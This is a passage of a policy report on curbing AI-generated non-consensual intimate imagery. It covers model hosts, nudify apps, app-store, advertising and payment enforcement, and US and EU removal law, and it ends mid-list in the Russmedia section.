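The reporting does not fully support Kamachee and colleagues' statement that some models stayed up for nearly five months despite multiple requests. Transformer found one model that had been on Hugging Face for almost five months and was still there, so its uploader must have posted it before Civitai's ban. The "multiple requests" in 404 Media's article were requests for comment. Hugging Face was clearly slow to act on published reports and did not fully act on specific ones, but nobody has established how long it usually takes to remove a model.

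### How much the ban reduced

The re-uploads that 404 Media found were about a tenth of what Civitai had deleted. The ban did not necessarily eliminate the rest, because the journalist searched only one host through one index, and hundreds of people on Discord were still re-uploading. Many others had private copies. When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user reported spending an hour downloading every celebrity model on his list of favourites, in case they disappeared.

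The ban probably affected new models more than old ones. In December 2024, people were adding almost 2,400 models a month to Civitai, which had at least 12 million monthly visitors and showed each model with examples of its output. After the ban, anyone who wanted an old model had to know that the archive existed and search it by name. The archive is also of little use for making pictures of a classmate or former girlfriend, because nobody has made a model of them yet. Someone who wanted such pictures could no longer openly commission a model on Civitai, but could still train one at home.

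Measuring the ban's effect would require monthly counts of new likeness models and their downloads on every major host, before and after May 2025. These counts don't exist. Hugging Face gives researchers only monthly downloads, Civitai gives only lifetime totals, and many of the models have generic titles that make them hard to identify. Even good counts would be hard to interpret, because the deepfake site MrDeepfakes closed in the same month. From the available evidence, I think the ban made these models considerably harder to stumble upon but only slightly harder for a determined person to get.

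### Models as content and as tools

Models of named people are the easy cases for a moderator. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, explain why other models are much harder to moderate. A model may have memorised some of its training data and may reproduce it on request, so hosting a model from which abuse images are easy to extract is much like hosting a compressed file of them. A model can also make things its creator never thought of, and the host has to decide which of those possible outputs count against the model.

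Gorwa and Veale distinguish three standards a host can use to judge a model. It can consider the model's intended use, which it infers from the model's page. It can wait for realised misuse and act once it learns of some. Or it can consider potential use, meaning anything harmful that the model could do. They compare these to legal liability based on intent, liability based on knowledge, and strict liability, which requires neither. Intended use is the easiest to judge, but uploaders can disguise it, as the archivists did. Realised misuse happens on other people's computers, where the host can't see it. A standard based on potential use would rule out almost any capable image model.

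The law does not settle which standard to apply. The EU's hosting exemption depends on whether the host knows about illegal content, and a notice gives it that knowledge only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal or factual examination. This rule works for a photograph, but confirming a complaint about what a model can do may require a technical test.

It may also be unclear whether the model is illegal. Transformer noted that, as of July 2025, neither the US nor the UK had explicitly banned distributing tools for making NCII. British law on CSAM goes further. It covers data that someone can convert into an indecent image, and Gorwa and Veale think some models would qualify.

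Hosts also fit badly into the newer rules. The Digital Services Act reserves its strictest duties for services with 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub, a much older software-sharing site, reported only 11 to 12 million in 2023, and Gorwa and Veale expected Hugging Face to be smaller. As they read it, the AI Act treats a host as neither the developer nor the user of a model. A host might count as a distributor, but that would conflict with the hosting exemption. In the US, Section 230 generally protects hosts, though California has since given hosting platforms a duty concerning labels. The lack of legal pressure on Civitai probably helps explain why payment processors played such a large part in the ban.

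### Ways of moderating models

Hosts often make a model less convenient to use instead of deleting it. In 2022 a YouTuber uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on posts from an extremist forum, to Hugging Face. The company's chief executive first proposed adding warnings and switching off the online demonstration. Staff eventually blocked the model completely because they could not find a way to restrict it to research. GitHub once required people to log in before downloading a face-swapping tool, but later dropped the requirement. Such measures discourage casual visitors, but anyone who downloads the file can share it.

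Hugging Face has also enforced the licences that developers attach to their models. In 2023 it removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping singing, because the licence of some underlying software prohibited political uses, but 404 Media found that it still hosted similar models of Joe Biden. Gorwa and Veale doubt that a host should enforce whatever terms a developer writes.

Human review works only if it covers the right models. In 2023 Civitai promised that a person would check new images from any model of a real person or a minor, but only if the uploader had labelled the model that way. Civitai seems to have handled CSAM better. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models specialised for producing CSAM and removing five to ten such models a month, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models intended to depict photorealistic minors. However, they searched by name and tag, which could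 miss such models because few people would label them openly.

Hash matching would have made it much more laborious to re-upload thousands of deleted files at once. The Zurich researchers' list included a digital fingerprint of each deleted file, and an exact copy has the same fingerprint whatever its page is called. Hugging Face could have compared the list with its own files, and two hosts that exchanged such lists could do this routinely. The check would miss new models and any copy that had been slightly altered.

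Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts require evidence of consent before accepting a new model of a real person. Uploaders would have to provide that evidence, which they are better placed to do than the host. The rule would also prevent some legitimate satire, since a subject like Vladimir Putin, who was depicted by two of the re-uploaded models, is unlikely to consent. A host could exempt politicians from the consent rule and still prohibit sexual uses.

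Gorwa and Veale propose standard "evidence packs" that tell people what to submit when they report a model, such as proof of misuse elsewhere or a test of what it can produce. They also worry about hosts removing too many models. GitHub set aside $1 million to help developers contest copyright claims against their software, but people who make models have nothing similar if a host wrongly removes their work.

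### Why creators listen to each other

Hosts' rules may influence model creators less than the hosts would like. Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026), in *Policy or Community?*, interviewed 19 people in the US who make image models independently, mostly out of personal interest. The creators generally supported rules against explicit harms, but they had no clear way to verify that a model was safe. They were also unsure who was responsible for what, because they had built on models that other people trained and other people would use the models they made.

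A policy page doesn't resolve that uncertainty, so creators often relied on their own judgement and their audience's reactions. Groups of fellow creators shared knowledge, negotiated norms, decided who was credible and offered some shelter from the exposure of a large public site. Twelve of the 19 creators shared models in private Discord groups. Six of them shared models nowhere else, so the rules of Civitai and Hugging Face did not apply to them.

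This is a small group of volunteers, many of whom make things like anime characters, and people who make sexual deepfakes might answer differently. Community norms can also work against a host. The archivists who re-uploaded Civitai's models were a well-organised community too, and they shared the aim of undoing its policy.

### The hosts' defence, and 2026

Hosts can reasonably say they cannot examine every model. Hugging Face has more than a million, and Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023. Many models also have ambiguous purposes. Researchers may need a model that produces abuse to build software that detects it, and someone may want a celebrity's likeness for harmless fan art. When Transformer asked about the re-uploads, Hugging Face replied that it was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report any they found.

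In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words often associated with NCII and CSAM and found more than 29,000 models, especially on Civitai. Several of the words are ordinary, so a match proves little about any one model, and a host that deleted every match would also remove many harmless models.

These arguments are strong for general-purpose models but much weaker for the re-uploads. Hugging Face did not need to examine a million models to find them, because a list existed and a few accounts had uploaded many of the files. Research is hardly a plausible reason for uploading thousands of models of actresses and influencers under meaningless titles, and where the filename was explicit, the model's purpose was clear. Failing to discover the models was more excusable than leaving some of them up after Hugging Face had received their addresses.

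A year later, in July 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics reported that Hugging Face hosted tools for making sexual deepfakes and that users could compare and improve them there, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. This shows that the problem persisted after the publicity of 2025, but not whether it had grown or whether Hugging Face had become quicker to respond. Researchers could measure its response time fairly easily by reporting a sample of clear violations and recording how long each one stays online.

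## Nudify apps and the companies that supply them

A model from Civitai or Hugging Face is of little use to someone who can't run it. Nudify apps sell the finished picture instead, usually through an ordinary website where the customer uploads a photo and pays.

For *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2025), Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues examined 20 popular nudify sites in July 2024. They recorded what each site advertised and how it charged. They did not test how well the sites worked, because they thought it unethical to give such operators a photo of anyone. Nineteen of the 20 specialised in undressing women, and half offered to place the person in a sexual act. Only half mentioned that the user should have the person's consent, and fewer asked the user to confirm it. Five let their highest-paying customers send photos to the service automatically from other programs.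 One operator can therefore supply several storefronts, and closing a storefront may leave the service behind it running.

### Customers, payments and hosting

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches online harms, found 181 sites that could undress people in uploaded photos. According to ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the sites had more than 40 million unique visitors a month, 9 million of them on the busiest site. Some of the sites are general image editors with poor safeguards, so not every visitor came to undress somebody. Prices start at about $1 per image, often after a few free ones. Of the 163 sites that people in the UK could open in April 2026, only two checked that users were adults.

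On the ten most visited nudify sites, 52% of visits came directly, from people who typed the address or had saved it. Search engines brought 25%, and links from other sites, helped by programmes that pay commission for new customers, brought 16%. Social media and display adverts together brought only about 6%. Individual sites differ widely, however. In January 2025, 404 Media's *Instagram ads send this nudify site 90 percent of its traffic* described one that depended almost entirely on adverts. Adverts probably matter more for recruiting customers than the 6% suggests, because someone who discovers a site through an advert and later returns to it directly counts as a direct visitor the second time.

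Teenagers often already know where to find nudify apps. In a George Mason University survey of 557 US teenagers, more than half had used these tools on a picture of themselves or someone else, and more than a third said they had been victims (Bloomberg, in the Daily Herald, 2026). That seems high compared with a Thorn survey in which 16% of US teenagers knew someone who had been targeted by a deepfake as a minor (cited in a letter from Senator Ossoff's office, 2026). Still, both surveys suggest that use is common enough for many customers to hear about the sites from classmates, which advertising rules cannot prevent.

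Most nudify sites rent their infrastructure from well-known companies. Lakatos, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, reviewed 85 sites in 2025 for Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Their source code suggested that 62 of the sites used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery, which speeds up a site by keeping copies of it near its visitors. Visitors could sign in to 53 of the sites with a Google account. Ding and colleagues cite Indicator's estimate that the business is worth more than $36 million.

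Payments are harder to trace. Some of the sites took cards through PayPal, Coinbase (a cryptocurrency exchange) or a little-known intermediary. ISD found that many sites display the logos of familiar payment companies to look trustworthy, then route the money through cryptocurrency services. Others accept a virtual currency from the messaging app Telegram, which customers can buy through Apple's or Google's store, so the card company may see only that someone bought virtual currency.

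### Counting the apps in Apple's and Google's stores

Apple and Google both prohibit nudify apps. The Tech Transparency Project, a US group that campaigns for more accountability from large technology companies, tested how well the companies enforced this three times in 2026. It reported the tests, in order, in *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, and *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids*.

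| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| How testers found apps | Top search results and a journalist's list | First 10 results for 7 search terms | First 15 results for 14 search terms |
| Apps that could undress people | 55 on Google, 47 on Apple | 20 on Google, 18 on Apple | 135 in total |
| Downloads of those apps | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Revenue of those apps | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |

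The testers uploaded AI-generated pictures of clothed women and asked each app to undress them, or to put their faces on nude bodies. They used only free features. If an app had none, they judged it by the templates it displayed. The January total was 64 different apps, 38 of which were in both stores.

The three counts do not show a trend, because by October the searches included ordinary terms for photo and video editing, which bring up some of the most popular apps in the world. The download and revenue figures cover everything people have ever used the apps for, and many of the apps are face-swap tools, video generators or apps for trying on clothes. The counts also include apps that would show a person in a bikini but not nude. A lawyer for one developer said that Google had investigated the developer's app after the January count and found that it complied with the rules. The figures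 therefore show how many popular apps lack a reliable filter, but they are a poor measure of how many people use them for NCII.

After the first count, Apple said it had removed 28 apps, and Google removed 31. In April, about 40% of the apps in the search results could still undress people, and both stores were showing adverts for some of them. Apple then removed another 15 apps and Google removed seven. ISD easily found nudify apps in both stores in March, but by June the same searches no longer returned them.

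By October both stores had blocked four of the most explicit search terms. This should stop some impulsive users, but ordinary searches still led to apps with the same capability. Testers using accounts set up for a 13-year-old boy could download dozens of these apps, even with parental controls on, because the stores base age ratings on what developers report. Apps that the stores had removed still worked on the test phones. A cloud host could disable even these apps if they generate their images on its servers.

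When an app has ordinary uses, improving its filter is better than removing it. A Polish developer strengthened its checks within days of learning that its app for trying on clothes had produced a nude image. Two other apps that produced nude images in January no longer did so in April, though they still produced bikini images. The threat of removal gives app stores influence even over large companies, and Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok.

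This works badly against developers who deceive the store. In autumn 2026 AI Forensics, the non-profit that had criticised Hugging Face, described a network of apps that looked like hairstyle editors or pet-portrait tools. People who arrived through certain adverts on Meta's platforms saw a different interface for making sexual images. In *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*, 林 (2026) reports that the researchers found records of 444 linked apps. On 11 September, 27 of them were still on Google Play and 21 on Apple's store. Apple said the apps had followed its rules when it reviewed them and that the developers changed the content afterwards. It removed 19 after journalists supplied the web addresses involved, and Google had already removed most of the apps the journalists asked about.

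Apple could not have caught these apps by checking each one more carefully before approval, but Meta had the adverts, which promised something the store pages did not mention. AI Forensics connected the adverts to the store pages by starting from the adverts and the apps' own settings. The stores and the advertising network could make the same connection if they told each other what they had removed. In October, Apple explicitly banned apps that generate NCII and features that appear only after review, but it can enforce the ban on hidden features only if someone finds them.

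### Traffic after the interventions of 2025

Between May and August 2025, MrDeepFakes closed, San Francisco announced it had shut down ten nudify sites, Meta sued an advertiser, and 47 state attorneys general wrote to search engines and payment companies. If these measures had greatly reduced demand, traffic to the remaining sites should have fallen by autumn.

According to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025), ten of the leading sites received a combined total of more than 10 million visits in October, 4% more than six months earlier. One large site had 1.98 million, over twice its monthly average from December to May. If that site was among the ten, it gained about a million visits while the group gained only about 400,000, so the other nine together must have lost visits. Customers may have moved from weakened sites to a stronger one, or the site may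 have advertised more. The figures also leave out any traffic lost when other sites closed, so total use could have fallen even though traffic to the leading sites grew.

San Francisco's city attorney sued operators of nudify sites and announced in June 2025 that ten sites had shut down. No study seems to have tracked where the sites' visitors went or whether the operators opened new sites. ISD found that small groups of connected operators run many nudify sites and share hosting and branding across them, which would make reopening fairly easy.

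In July 2026 the city turned to suppliers, sending Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). The letters relied on a California law against knowingly or recklessly helping to create such images and asked for a reply within 28 days (InternetUA, 2026, *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей*). Apple said it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts. A city can pressure a Californian company much more easily than an operator abroad. The disguised apps that AI Forensics found, for example, led back to developers in China and a company in Hong Kong (Gangwar, 2026, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*).

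In June 2025 Meta sued the company behind a network of nudify apps. Judging by the names, the network probably included the site that got 90% of its traffic from Instagram. Other advertisers kept promoting such apps on Meta's platforms. Indicator found more than 25,000 of these adverts in 2025, and its later audit, *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026), identified at least 4,431 that had appeared since 4 December. Some apparently led to services that never delivered the promised nudes.

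The number of adverts found depends heavily on how hard someone looks. AI Forensics identified more than 84,000 in 2026 that matched the pattern of the network it was studying, while Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* used a smaller sample. Indicator's count is more damaging for Meta because 5,909 of those adverts promoted sites or publishers that Indicator had already reported to the company. Meta could have stopped these by checking new adverts against names it already had.

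Meta also depends on other companies to bring it advertisers. In July 2026 the Tech Transparency Project traced thousands of these adverts to GatherOne, one of Meta's official partners in China. Meta said that it takes "aggressive steps" against nudify apps and can penalise advertisers or end their contracts. It later reported acting against 11,600 advertising accounts linked to the AI Forensics network and blocking adverts for 209 apps. This response is much larger than one lawsuit, but it is too recent to know whether it worked.

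In letters sent in August 2025, the attorneys general asked Google, Microsoft and Yahoo to warn people who searched for deepfake tools and steer them elsewhere. They asked Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Apple Pay and Google Pay to refuse sellers they had been told about and to look for others. An ISD search audit published two months later still found nudify apps on all three search engines, though the researchers may have done the searches before the letters went out. In 2026, a quarter of visits to the leading nudify sites still came from search engines. Nobody has published a comparable figure from before the letters, so the letters' effect on search is unknown.

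The payment letters probably had less effect on these sites than similar pressure had on Civitai, which had plenty of lawful business to protect and changed its rules to keep its payment processors. A nudify site has no such business, so it can't satisfy the processor by removing part of what it sells. It can switch to cryptocurrency, which is less convenient and probably drives away some impulsive customers but not committed ones.

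MrDeepFakes had more than 650,000 users and combined videos, a forum and a market for commissioned fakes. In May 2025 the site announced that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that the site had lost too much data to continue. Losing the data may have mattered as much as losing the provider, since a site with good backups could have moved to another company. Nobody has identified the provider or its reasons.

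The best evidence on displacement comes from the closure of MrDeepFakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no drop in sexual deepfakes on three other sites, but they did not follow individual users from MrDeepFakes. Their study also doesn't cover nudify apps, so it can't show whether people who used to commission fakes began making their own.

### Which models the apps use

None of these measures puts pressure on whoever trained the model. Nudify sites commonly say they use AI but don't name the model. Some may still run on the small face-swapping models that Ding and Suresh emphasise. But *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of 4chan, points out that those tools took considerable skill to use and attributes the large growth since then to diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. If most apps now run on variants of open-weight image models, the choices that companies such as Stability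 AI and Alibaba make before release could matter a great deal.

In its April tests, the Tech Transparency Project found an app that produced a topless image after telling the user that xAI might process the photo. The app's Tokyo-based developer confirmed that it used Grok, said he had had "no idea" it could make such extreme content, and tightened its settings. In the same tests, Grok's own app refused to undress women. xAI evidently had a working safeguard in its own app that did not protect people whose photos arrived through another company's app. Because Grok runs on xAI's servers, xAI could have applied the same check to both.

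That connection came to light only because the app displayed a notice. For most apps, a victim who wants to hold a model developer responsible cannot prove whose model made the picture. Researchers also can't estimate how many NCII images any developer's safeguards have prevented. App stores could require image apps to name their models. Dishonest app developers would lie, but the Tokyo developer would presumably have told the truth, and a store that found a failure could then have notified xAI directly. Lawsuits could also provide this information if courts make operators disclose what software they use.

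### Whether suppliers should police their customers

A serious objection to asking suppliers to do this work is that a cloud host or payment processor can only cut off a whole business, usually without a hearing. A few such companies serve most of the internet, so if they drop customers because of public pressure, they can end speech that no court would ban. Unpopular but legal businesses, such as those that sell consensual pornography, are likely to suffer first. The Civitai ban, for example, removed models meant for satire and harmless fan art along with those meant for abuse.

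The objection is much weaker for a service whose only product is fake nude images of people in uploaded photos. Ding and Suresh argue that in such cases the technology itself is malicious, and that it is a mistake to blame the harm on a few bad users. Gibson and colleagues found that most nudify sites did not ask users to confirm consent. Someone could upload a photo of herself, or of a partner who agreed, but a site that cannot distinguish a consenting partner from a classmate is still selling abuse.

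Deciding which services count as nudify apps is difficult. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph*, a report on how these services promote themselves, counted a service only if it advertised non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or if the researchers had high confidence that it offered NCII. The report treated AI companions and adult entertainment, which need not show real people, as separate categories. Suppliers could use a similar test, since they can read a site's advertising without inspecting any customer's pictures. The test would not count a clothes try-on app with a faulty filter as a nudify app, and the supplier could ask the developer to fix the filter. However, it would miss disguised apps until someone exposed them.

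Suppliers also differ in how neutral they can claim to be. Apple and Google already review and rank apps and take up to 30% of in-app payments. Meta approves adverts and earns money from each one. These companies choose what to promote, so it is reasonable to expect them to search actively for nudify services. Google's sign-in service and the payment companies deal directly with the site and can withdraw without taking it offline, so a mistake is easier to correct. Cloud hosts and content-delivery companies can do the most damage by mistake, so a better rule for them is to act on specific evidence from a court, regulator or credible researcher, tell the customer why, and allow an appeal. Even that modest duty could affect many sites at once, since two companies served 62 of the 85 sites that Lakatos reviewed.

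## The Take It Down Act and the Digital Services Act: removing images after posting

A content platform can delete a single picture, which a cloud host or payment company usually can't, but it normally does so only after someone complains. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has given platforms 48 hours to act on a complaint about NCII. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets no fixed deadline but covers every kind of illegal content. A 2024 experiment on X, run before the US had such a law, suggests that removal depends heavily on whether a complaint has legal force.

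### Fifty nude images on X

For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues generated pictures of five fictional women, nude from the waist up. They used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. Ten new X accounts each posted all five pictures, making 50 posts. The researchers waited at least ten days, to give X time to find the posts by itself, and then reported them while posing as the women. They sent half the reports through X's form for non-consensual nudity and half through its form for copyright infringement. The messages were similar, except that the nudity reports claimed to be from the person in the photo and the copyright reports from the photo's copyright owner.

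| | Copyright reports | Nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | None removed |
| Posting accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |

X removed all the copyright-reported pictures of each woman within minutes of one another, so it may have made about five decisions in each group instead of 25. Even then, five removals in one group and none in the other would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

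The likely explanation is that only the copyright form had legal force. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a platform that ignores a valid notice can lose its protection against a lawsuit by the copyright owner, and damages can reach $150,000 per work. X's nudity policy was only the company's own rule, and Section 230 generally protected X from lawsuits if it did nothing. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), Li Qiwei, the study's lead author, says that legal pressure works and platform goodwill does not.

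The two forms also differed in ways that could have affected the result. The copyright form required a link to the original picture and a legal statement, which may have made the claims look easier to verify. The nudity form required official identification, which fictional women do not have. However, X never asked for anything further after the nudity reports, whereas in a pretest it asked for more information when a copyright report was too brief.

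The pictures also carried pornographic hashtags on a site that allows consensual adult nudity, so a moderator could tell only from the report that anything was wrong. The posts averaged about eight views each, and X may respond faster to popular posts. The audit covered one company, and all five fictional women were young and white. It is strong evidence that X ignored this kind of report in 2024. It can't show how X has behaved since the law changed, but a repeat of the audit could.

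Copyright is a poor substitute for a privacy law. The copyright in a photo usually belongs to whoever took it, so a victim can use the DMCA for a stolen selfie but not for a picture her former partner took. Her complaint must also include her name and address, and in the audit X forwarded the whole complaint to the account that posted the picture. Victims who use platforms' own reporting systems often fare badly too. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025), based on interviews with 13 such victims, describes the process as hostile, opaque and ineffective.

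### Who must remove what under the Take It Down Act

The US Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes publishing NCII a crime and requires platforms to remove it. The criminal part, in force since May 2025, covers real pictures and "digital forgeries", which must be so realistic that a reasonable person could not tell them from authentic ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the person depicted is an adult and three if they are a minor. Threatening to publish is also a crime. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that the Act does not criminalise making or possessing NCII, so someone who makes a fake nude of an adult colleague and keeps it to himself does not break this law.

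The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026. It applies to any website or app that serves the public and either mainly provides a forum for users' content or regularly publishes NCII. Broadband providers and email are exempt, as are sites that mostly publish content they select themselves and only allow comments. In its guidance for businesses, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, lists social media, messaging, gaming, and image and video sharing services as covered.

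Several companies from earlier in the chain don't fit this definition well. A search engine is not mainly a forum, so a victim probably can't use the Act to remove a picture from search results. A model host such as Civitai may well be a forum, but a model file is not a picture, so the Act probably wouldn't help a woman get a model of herself taken down.

A valid removal request needs only four things:

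- a signature from the person depicted or someone authorised to act for them;
- enough information for the platform to find the picture;
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that they did not consent, with any relevant information;
- contact details.

The Act does not require identification, a street address or an account on the platform. Once it has a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the picture and make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies". In a pretest, Qiwei and colleagues found that when they reported one copy of a picture, X left a duplicate up, even if the same account had posted both. The duty to remove copies would correct this failure.

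The Act doesn't define "reasonable efforts" or "identical." Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, calls "reasonable efforts" unclear. The meaning of "identical" may matter more, because platforms often compress pictures when users upload them, which changes the file but not what people see. If "identical" means every byte must match, a platform could leave up copies that look exactly like the original.

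The Take It Down Act takes its definition of an intimate picture from a 2022 law. The definition covers nudity and sexual conduct, so it leaves out fake pictures of people in bikinis. Such a picture can still humiliate someone, but a platform would have to rely on its own rules or another law to remove it.

The FTC enforces the removal duty and can seek up to $53,088 per violation, including from non-profits. The Act does not give victims the right to sue a platform themselves. If a platform ignores a request, the victim can complain to the FTC, but the agency might not act.

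### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC (2026) wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, X, TikTok and Apple, the week before the duty took effect, and opened a complaints website on the day it did. For Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, reviewers checked 16 apps and platforms three times that month. By the deadline, they had found some way to report synthetic NCII on all of them except Apple's App Store. This shows that most platforms had a form, as X already did in 2024, but not that they acted on the reports.

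The day after the deadline, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies offering nudify tools. In its template letter, the FTC alleged that the sites had no process for requesting removal but noted that this was not a formal finding. The removal duty is a poor fit for such sites because they could add a removal form and go on selling fake nudes. If a site shows each picture only to the customer who ordered it, the victim may never find anything to report. The FTC would need a different law to stop these sites from making the pictures.

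Prosecutors have got results sooner. Orrick reports two arrests in New York around the deadline. ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026), another law firm's review, reports that the Justice Department announced a criminal case in June against websites that allegedly published AI-generated NCII, and seized their domain names. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that in September a court sentenced a man to 15 years in prison, the first sentence in a case under the Act. His crimes involved real and AI-generated images and threats of violence against numerous victims. The Act's maximum is two or three years per offence, so other crimes or multiple counts must account for most of that sentence.

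The FTC seems not to have sued any platform under the Act. It was still asking the public for complaints in late September, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Six months is a short time for a federal investigation, so the lack of lawsuits doesn't mean that platforms are complying or that the FTC has lost interest. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law* warns that the vague requirements let companies do just enough to avoid the FTC's attention. Nobody outside the companies can check this properly, because the Act does not require them to publish how many requests they receive or how quickly they respond.

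### False reports and over-removal

Critics of the Act mostly accept that NCII is a serious harm, but they expect people to use the removal system against lawful speech. EFF, a US digital-rights group, argues that the system threatens free expression, privacy and due process, and that Congress should have improved the laws against NCII that 48 states already have. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship", citing its lack of safeguards and the risk of selective enforcement. President Trump added to the worry about selective enforcement in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the law himself because nobody was treated worse online than he was.

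A platform risks a fine if it wrongly refuses a removal request, but it is protected from liability for removing a lawful picture in good faith if the facts made the picture look unlawful. Suppose a post is worth five cents to the platform, which expects the FTC to fine it for one in every 10,000 genuine requests it refuses. Refusing a genuine request then has an expected cost of $5.31. Purely on cost, the platform should remove the post whenever the chance that the request is genuine exceeds about 1%. Paying someone to investigate would cost more than the post is worth.

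The DMCA creates a similar incentive but has some protections against abuse. Someone who knowingly makes a false copyright claim can owe damages, and the person who posted the material can send a counter-notice to have it restored. The Take It Down Act has neither protection. Its criminal part makes an exception for matters of public concern, but its removal duty does not, so a platform might have to remove a newsworthy nude photo that would be legal to publish.

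Supporters can reply that the Act covers a much narrower range of material than copyright does. A politician can't validly use it against a critical article or an ordinary unflattering photo. The state laws that EFF mentions mostly punish the person who shared the picture and do little to get it taken down, as Qiwei and colleagues note. Wrongly removing a lawful picture is also easier to correct than leaving an abusive one up, because the platform can restore the lawful picture a week later but can't make people forget what they saw. This reply is weaker for performers who earn a living from consensual nudity and could lose income to malicious reports.

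The audit is evidence for both sides. It shows that victims needed a legal right to removal. But X also removed all 25 images in response to the researchers' copyright claims, which were probably invalid, since US law generally doesn't grant copyright in purely AI-generated pictures. Legal pressure made the company act quickly but didn't make it check whether the claims were valid. Li also expects the new law to speed up removals, and warns of "collateral damage".

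The extent of the collateral damage is unknown. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asks companies to cover the Act in their existing transparency reports so that people can test the warnings of abuse. Useful figures would include how many requests each company rejected and how many removals it later reversed. Congress could add an appeal without slowing the first removal. The picture would stay down during the appeal, and the person who posted it would have to provide evidence of consent. Automatic restoration, as under the DMCA, would be dangerous because an abuser could get the picture restored by sending a counter-notice.

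### How the DSA divides the work

The DSA, which has applied in full since February 2024, has several of the safeguards that the Take It Down Act lacks. It leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU laws and the laws of each member state. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires all member states, by June 2027, to make it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent.

Under the hosting exemption in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a platform's liability for an illegal post depends on when it learns of the post. Article 16 requires every host to provide an easy way to report illegal content. A notice should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, confirm that the sender is acting in good faith and, except for CSAM offences, include the sender's name and email address. If a notice makes the illegality clear and the platform leaves the post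 up, it can lose the exemption. This gives platforms much the same reason to act on NCII as the DMCA gives them to act on copyright claims.

| | Take It Down Act | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Material covered | Intimate pictures published without consent | Anything illegal under EU or national law |
| Time limit | 48 hours from a valid request | Prompt removal, with no fixed limit |
| Copies | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical ones | No general duty to search |
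| Rights of the person who posted it | None in the Act | Reasons for removal and, on most platforms, an appeal |
| People who repeatedly file baseless reports | No provision | Most platforms must suspend their reports after a warning |
| Maximum fine | $53,088 per violation | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

Article 22 creates trusted flaggers, organisations that a national regulator has approved for their expertise and independence. Platforms must give their reports priority but still decide for themselves whether to remove the post. The regulator can withdraw the status from an organisation whose reports are often wrong. Li thinks that under the American law, victims still have to search for their own abuse, document it, report it and start again when it reappears. A hotline with trusted flagger status could do much of this for them, and its reports are probably more reliable than an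 anonymous stranger's.

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act bars governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything their users post. The rule protects privacy and free expression, but it also lets a platform usually wait for a notice before acting. Courts can still order a platform to block a particular item. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a defamation case against Facebook, that such an order can cover identical copies and versions with the same essential message, provided the company doesn't have to assess each one afresh.

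Article 34 also requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create at least once a year, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to minors. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks through measures such as changing how the service works, adjusting recommendations and marking deepfakes prominently. These measures can apply before anyone has complained. The European Commission's case against X over Grok, for example, concerns the company's duty to assess and reduce risks, not just its handling of particular reports.

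In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram made it needlessly difficult to report illegal content such as CSAM. Meta disagreed. If the Commission is right, a notice system can fail even when backed by large fines, because a platform doesn't have to act on notices that people give up on submitting.

### The Russmedia judgment

In *Russmedia* (C-492/23), the Court of Justice went much further and required checks before publication. In 2018 somebody used a Romanian website to post an advert that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photos and phone number. The website's owner, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her complaint, which would have been enough under an ordinary notice system, but other sites had already copied it.

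The court ruled in December 2025 that Russmedia was also responsible under EU data-protection law. It had not merely stored the advert for a customer. It published adverts for its own commercial purposes, and its terms allowed it to copy, change and share them. The court concluded that the operator of an online marketplace must:

1. identify adverts containing sensitive personal data, such as data about someone's sex life, before publishing them;
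2. check whether the advertiser is the person the data concern;
3. refuse the advert if not, unless the advertiser can show that the person explicitly consented or that another legal exception applies;
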